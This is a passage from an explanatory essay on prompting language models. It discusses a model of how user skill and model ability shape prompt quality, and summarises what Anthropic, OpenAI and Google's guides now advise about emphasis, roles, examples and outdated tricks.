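The answers became more consistent in all six areas, but worse on average in health and creative writing. The headline figure of 40.7 percent, for code, is the reduction in the standard deviation of a different score, which measures overlap with a reference text.

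In one published example, the program turns a request for a Python function that sorts a list into a more detailed request that names QuickSort, a particular sorting method. This suggests that the answers vary less because the program makes a choice that the user left open. QuickSort is probably a poor choice for everyday work, because Python already has a well-tested sorting function. Using precise terms is good advice for users who know what they want, but software that adds them has to guess, as GPT-4 did with the images.

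### Unequal skill and false tricks

Another objection to relying on users is that some are much better at prompting than others. Jahani and colleagues describe the problem with a simple model of a user who weighs quality against effort. The quality of the result is

Q = 1 − e^(−θsx),

where θ is the model's ability, s is the user's skill and x is the effort they put into the prompt. If each unit of effort costs k, the best choice of effort and the resulting quality are

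x* = ln(θs/k) / (θs) and Q* = 1 − k/(θs).

Suppose k is 0.05 and two users have skills of 0.5 and 1. On a model with ability 0.4, they reach qualities of 0.75 and 0.875. On a model with ability 0.8, they reach 0.875 and about 0.94, so the gap between them halves.

The experiment's results matched this prediction. The gain from the upgrade was about 0.022 for the weakest participants and 0.011 for the strongest. The paper labels its skill scale as deciles, but the averages work out only if the scale runs from 0 to 100. It is unclear whether rewriting their own prompts helped weaker users more than stronger ones. The estimated benefit of new prompts shrank with skill about as fast as the benefit of the new model did, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out that both groups benefited equally.

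Jahani and colleagues write that a better model encourages users to put in more effort, but according to their formula this is true only while θs is less than about 2.7 times k. Above that, users can get good results with less effort. In the example, the less skilled user's effort falls from 6.9 to 5.2. DALL-E 3 users wrote longer prompts, so more description was apparently still worth the effort with that model, but it might not be with a much stronger one.

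Tricks that don't work also waste people's time, and a user who sees only one or two answers can't easily spot them. Requarth complains about "prompt gurus" who fill social media with complicated instructions and promise to make people ten times more productive.

People who want to leave room for users can reply that almost all of these burdens come from searching for the right wording. Describing the mouse colonies takes a minute, requires no special skill and is still useful when a new model comes out. Requarth advises anyone who is stuck to think about how they would help a struggling student, such as by showing them a good example or asking them to reread the material.

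But users often can't tell which of the two jobs they are facing. Requarth also observes that a disappointing answer may be due to the prompt or to the limits of the technology. If the model also reacts to irrelevant wording, a user who adds the mouse colonies and gets a worse draft might wrongly conclude that the detail was unhelpful. A more reliable model would give people clearer feedback and help them learn to say what they want. This seems to matter more than the burden of the tricks themselves, because it affects even people who never use a trick.

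Developers can also go too far and train away distinctions that some users need. Whoever prepares the training data may treat "summarise this" and "assess this" as the same request, but a manager may want facts from the first and an opinion from the second. Leaving room for users therefore also means keeping the model responsive to small differences in wording that change the meaning.

### What the developers' guides now advise

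Anthropic and OpenAI now advise customers to use less emphasis. Anthropic warns that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 may overuse a tool if the system prompt says "CRITICAL: You MUST use this tool when...", and recommends writing "Use this tool when..." instead. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.5* recommends keeping words such as "ALWAYS" and "NEVER" for rules without exceptions, such as safety rules. Google also warns that a blanket order such as "do not guess" may make Gemini 3 fail at basic logic or arithmetic, and advises customers to tell the model which information to reason from. Anthropic doesn't always follow its own advice, though. One of its sample prompts for web design still ends by telling Claude that it is "critical" to think outside the box.

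The developers' prompting guides say less about roles. Anthropic still recommends giving Claude one, saying that even a single sentence affects its behaviour and tone. Its example, "You are a helpful coding assistant specializing in Python", also tells the model which programming language to use. OpenAI includes sample personalities in its GPT-5.5 guide but warns that they shouldn't replace clear goals. Its GPT-6 guide has no advice about expert roles, and neither does Google's *Prompt design strategies*, a general page about its Gemini models.

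None of these guides suggests telling the model that a job, a tip or a life depends on the answer. Schmid (2025), in *Gemini 3 Prompting*, a personal guide, reports that the model "favors directness over persuasion". Anthropic recommends giving the reason for an instruction. Instead of writing "NEVER use ellipses", a customer could explain that software will read the answer aloud and won't be able to pronounce them. This gives the model information about the task, so it can also avoid other symbols that would cause the same problem.

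Both Anthropic and OpenAI advise dropping older tricks. Anthropic tells customers to tone down old instructions to be thorough, because its 4.6 models may overreact to them. Asking Claude to check its work still catches errors reliably on most models, but Anthropic advises removing that request for Claude Opus 5, which already checks its work and may do so excessively if asked. Detailed instructions written for earlier models can also make Claude Fable 5's output worse. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI recommends starting again with the shortest prompt that does the job. For GPT-6 Astra, it strongly recommends checking every instruction file the model can read, because this model is more sensitive to them than its predecessors were.

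Google's general page, by contrast, advises users who get a poor answer to try different wording, because prompts that mean the same thing often get different responses. Morris complains about this same inconsistency in prompting, but the page presents it as something users can take advantage of. The page also recommends always including examples, and it still advises care with mathematics and logic problems, a warning that fits much older models better. Anthropic likewise calls examples one of the most reliable ways to control the format of an answer, but its engineers found that examples of how to use a tool made the newest Claude models explore fewer options.

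Keeping up with this advice takes work. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building with GPT-5* tells teams to save reliable prompts as templates and revisit them periodically. Anthropic has nine guides for particular models or pairs of models, and tells customers to test any technique measured on one model before using it on another. Sometimes a setting has replaced prompt wording altogether. In Anthropic's tests at medium effort or above, telling Claude Fable 5.2 to answer without deliberating did not stop it from thinking, so customers who want quicker answers should lower the effort setting instead.
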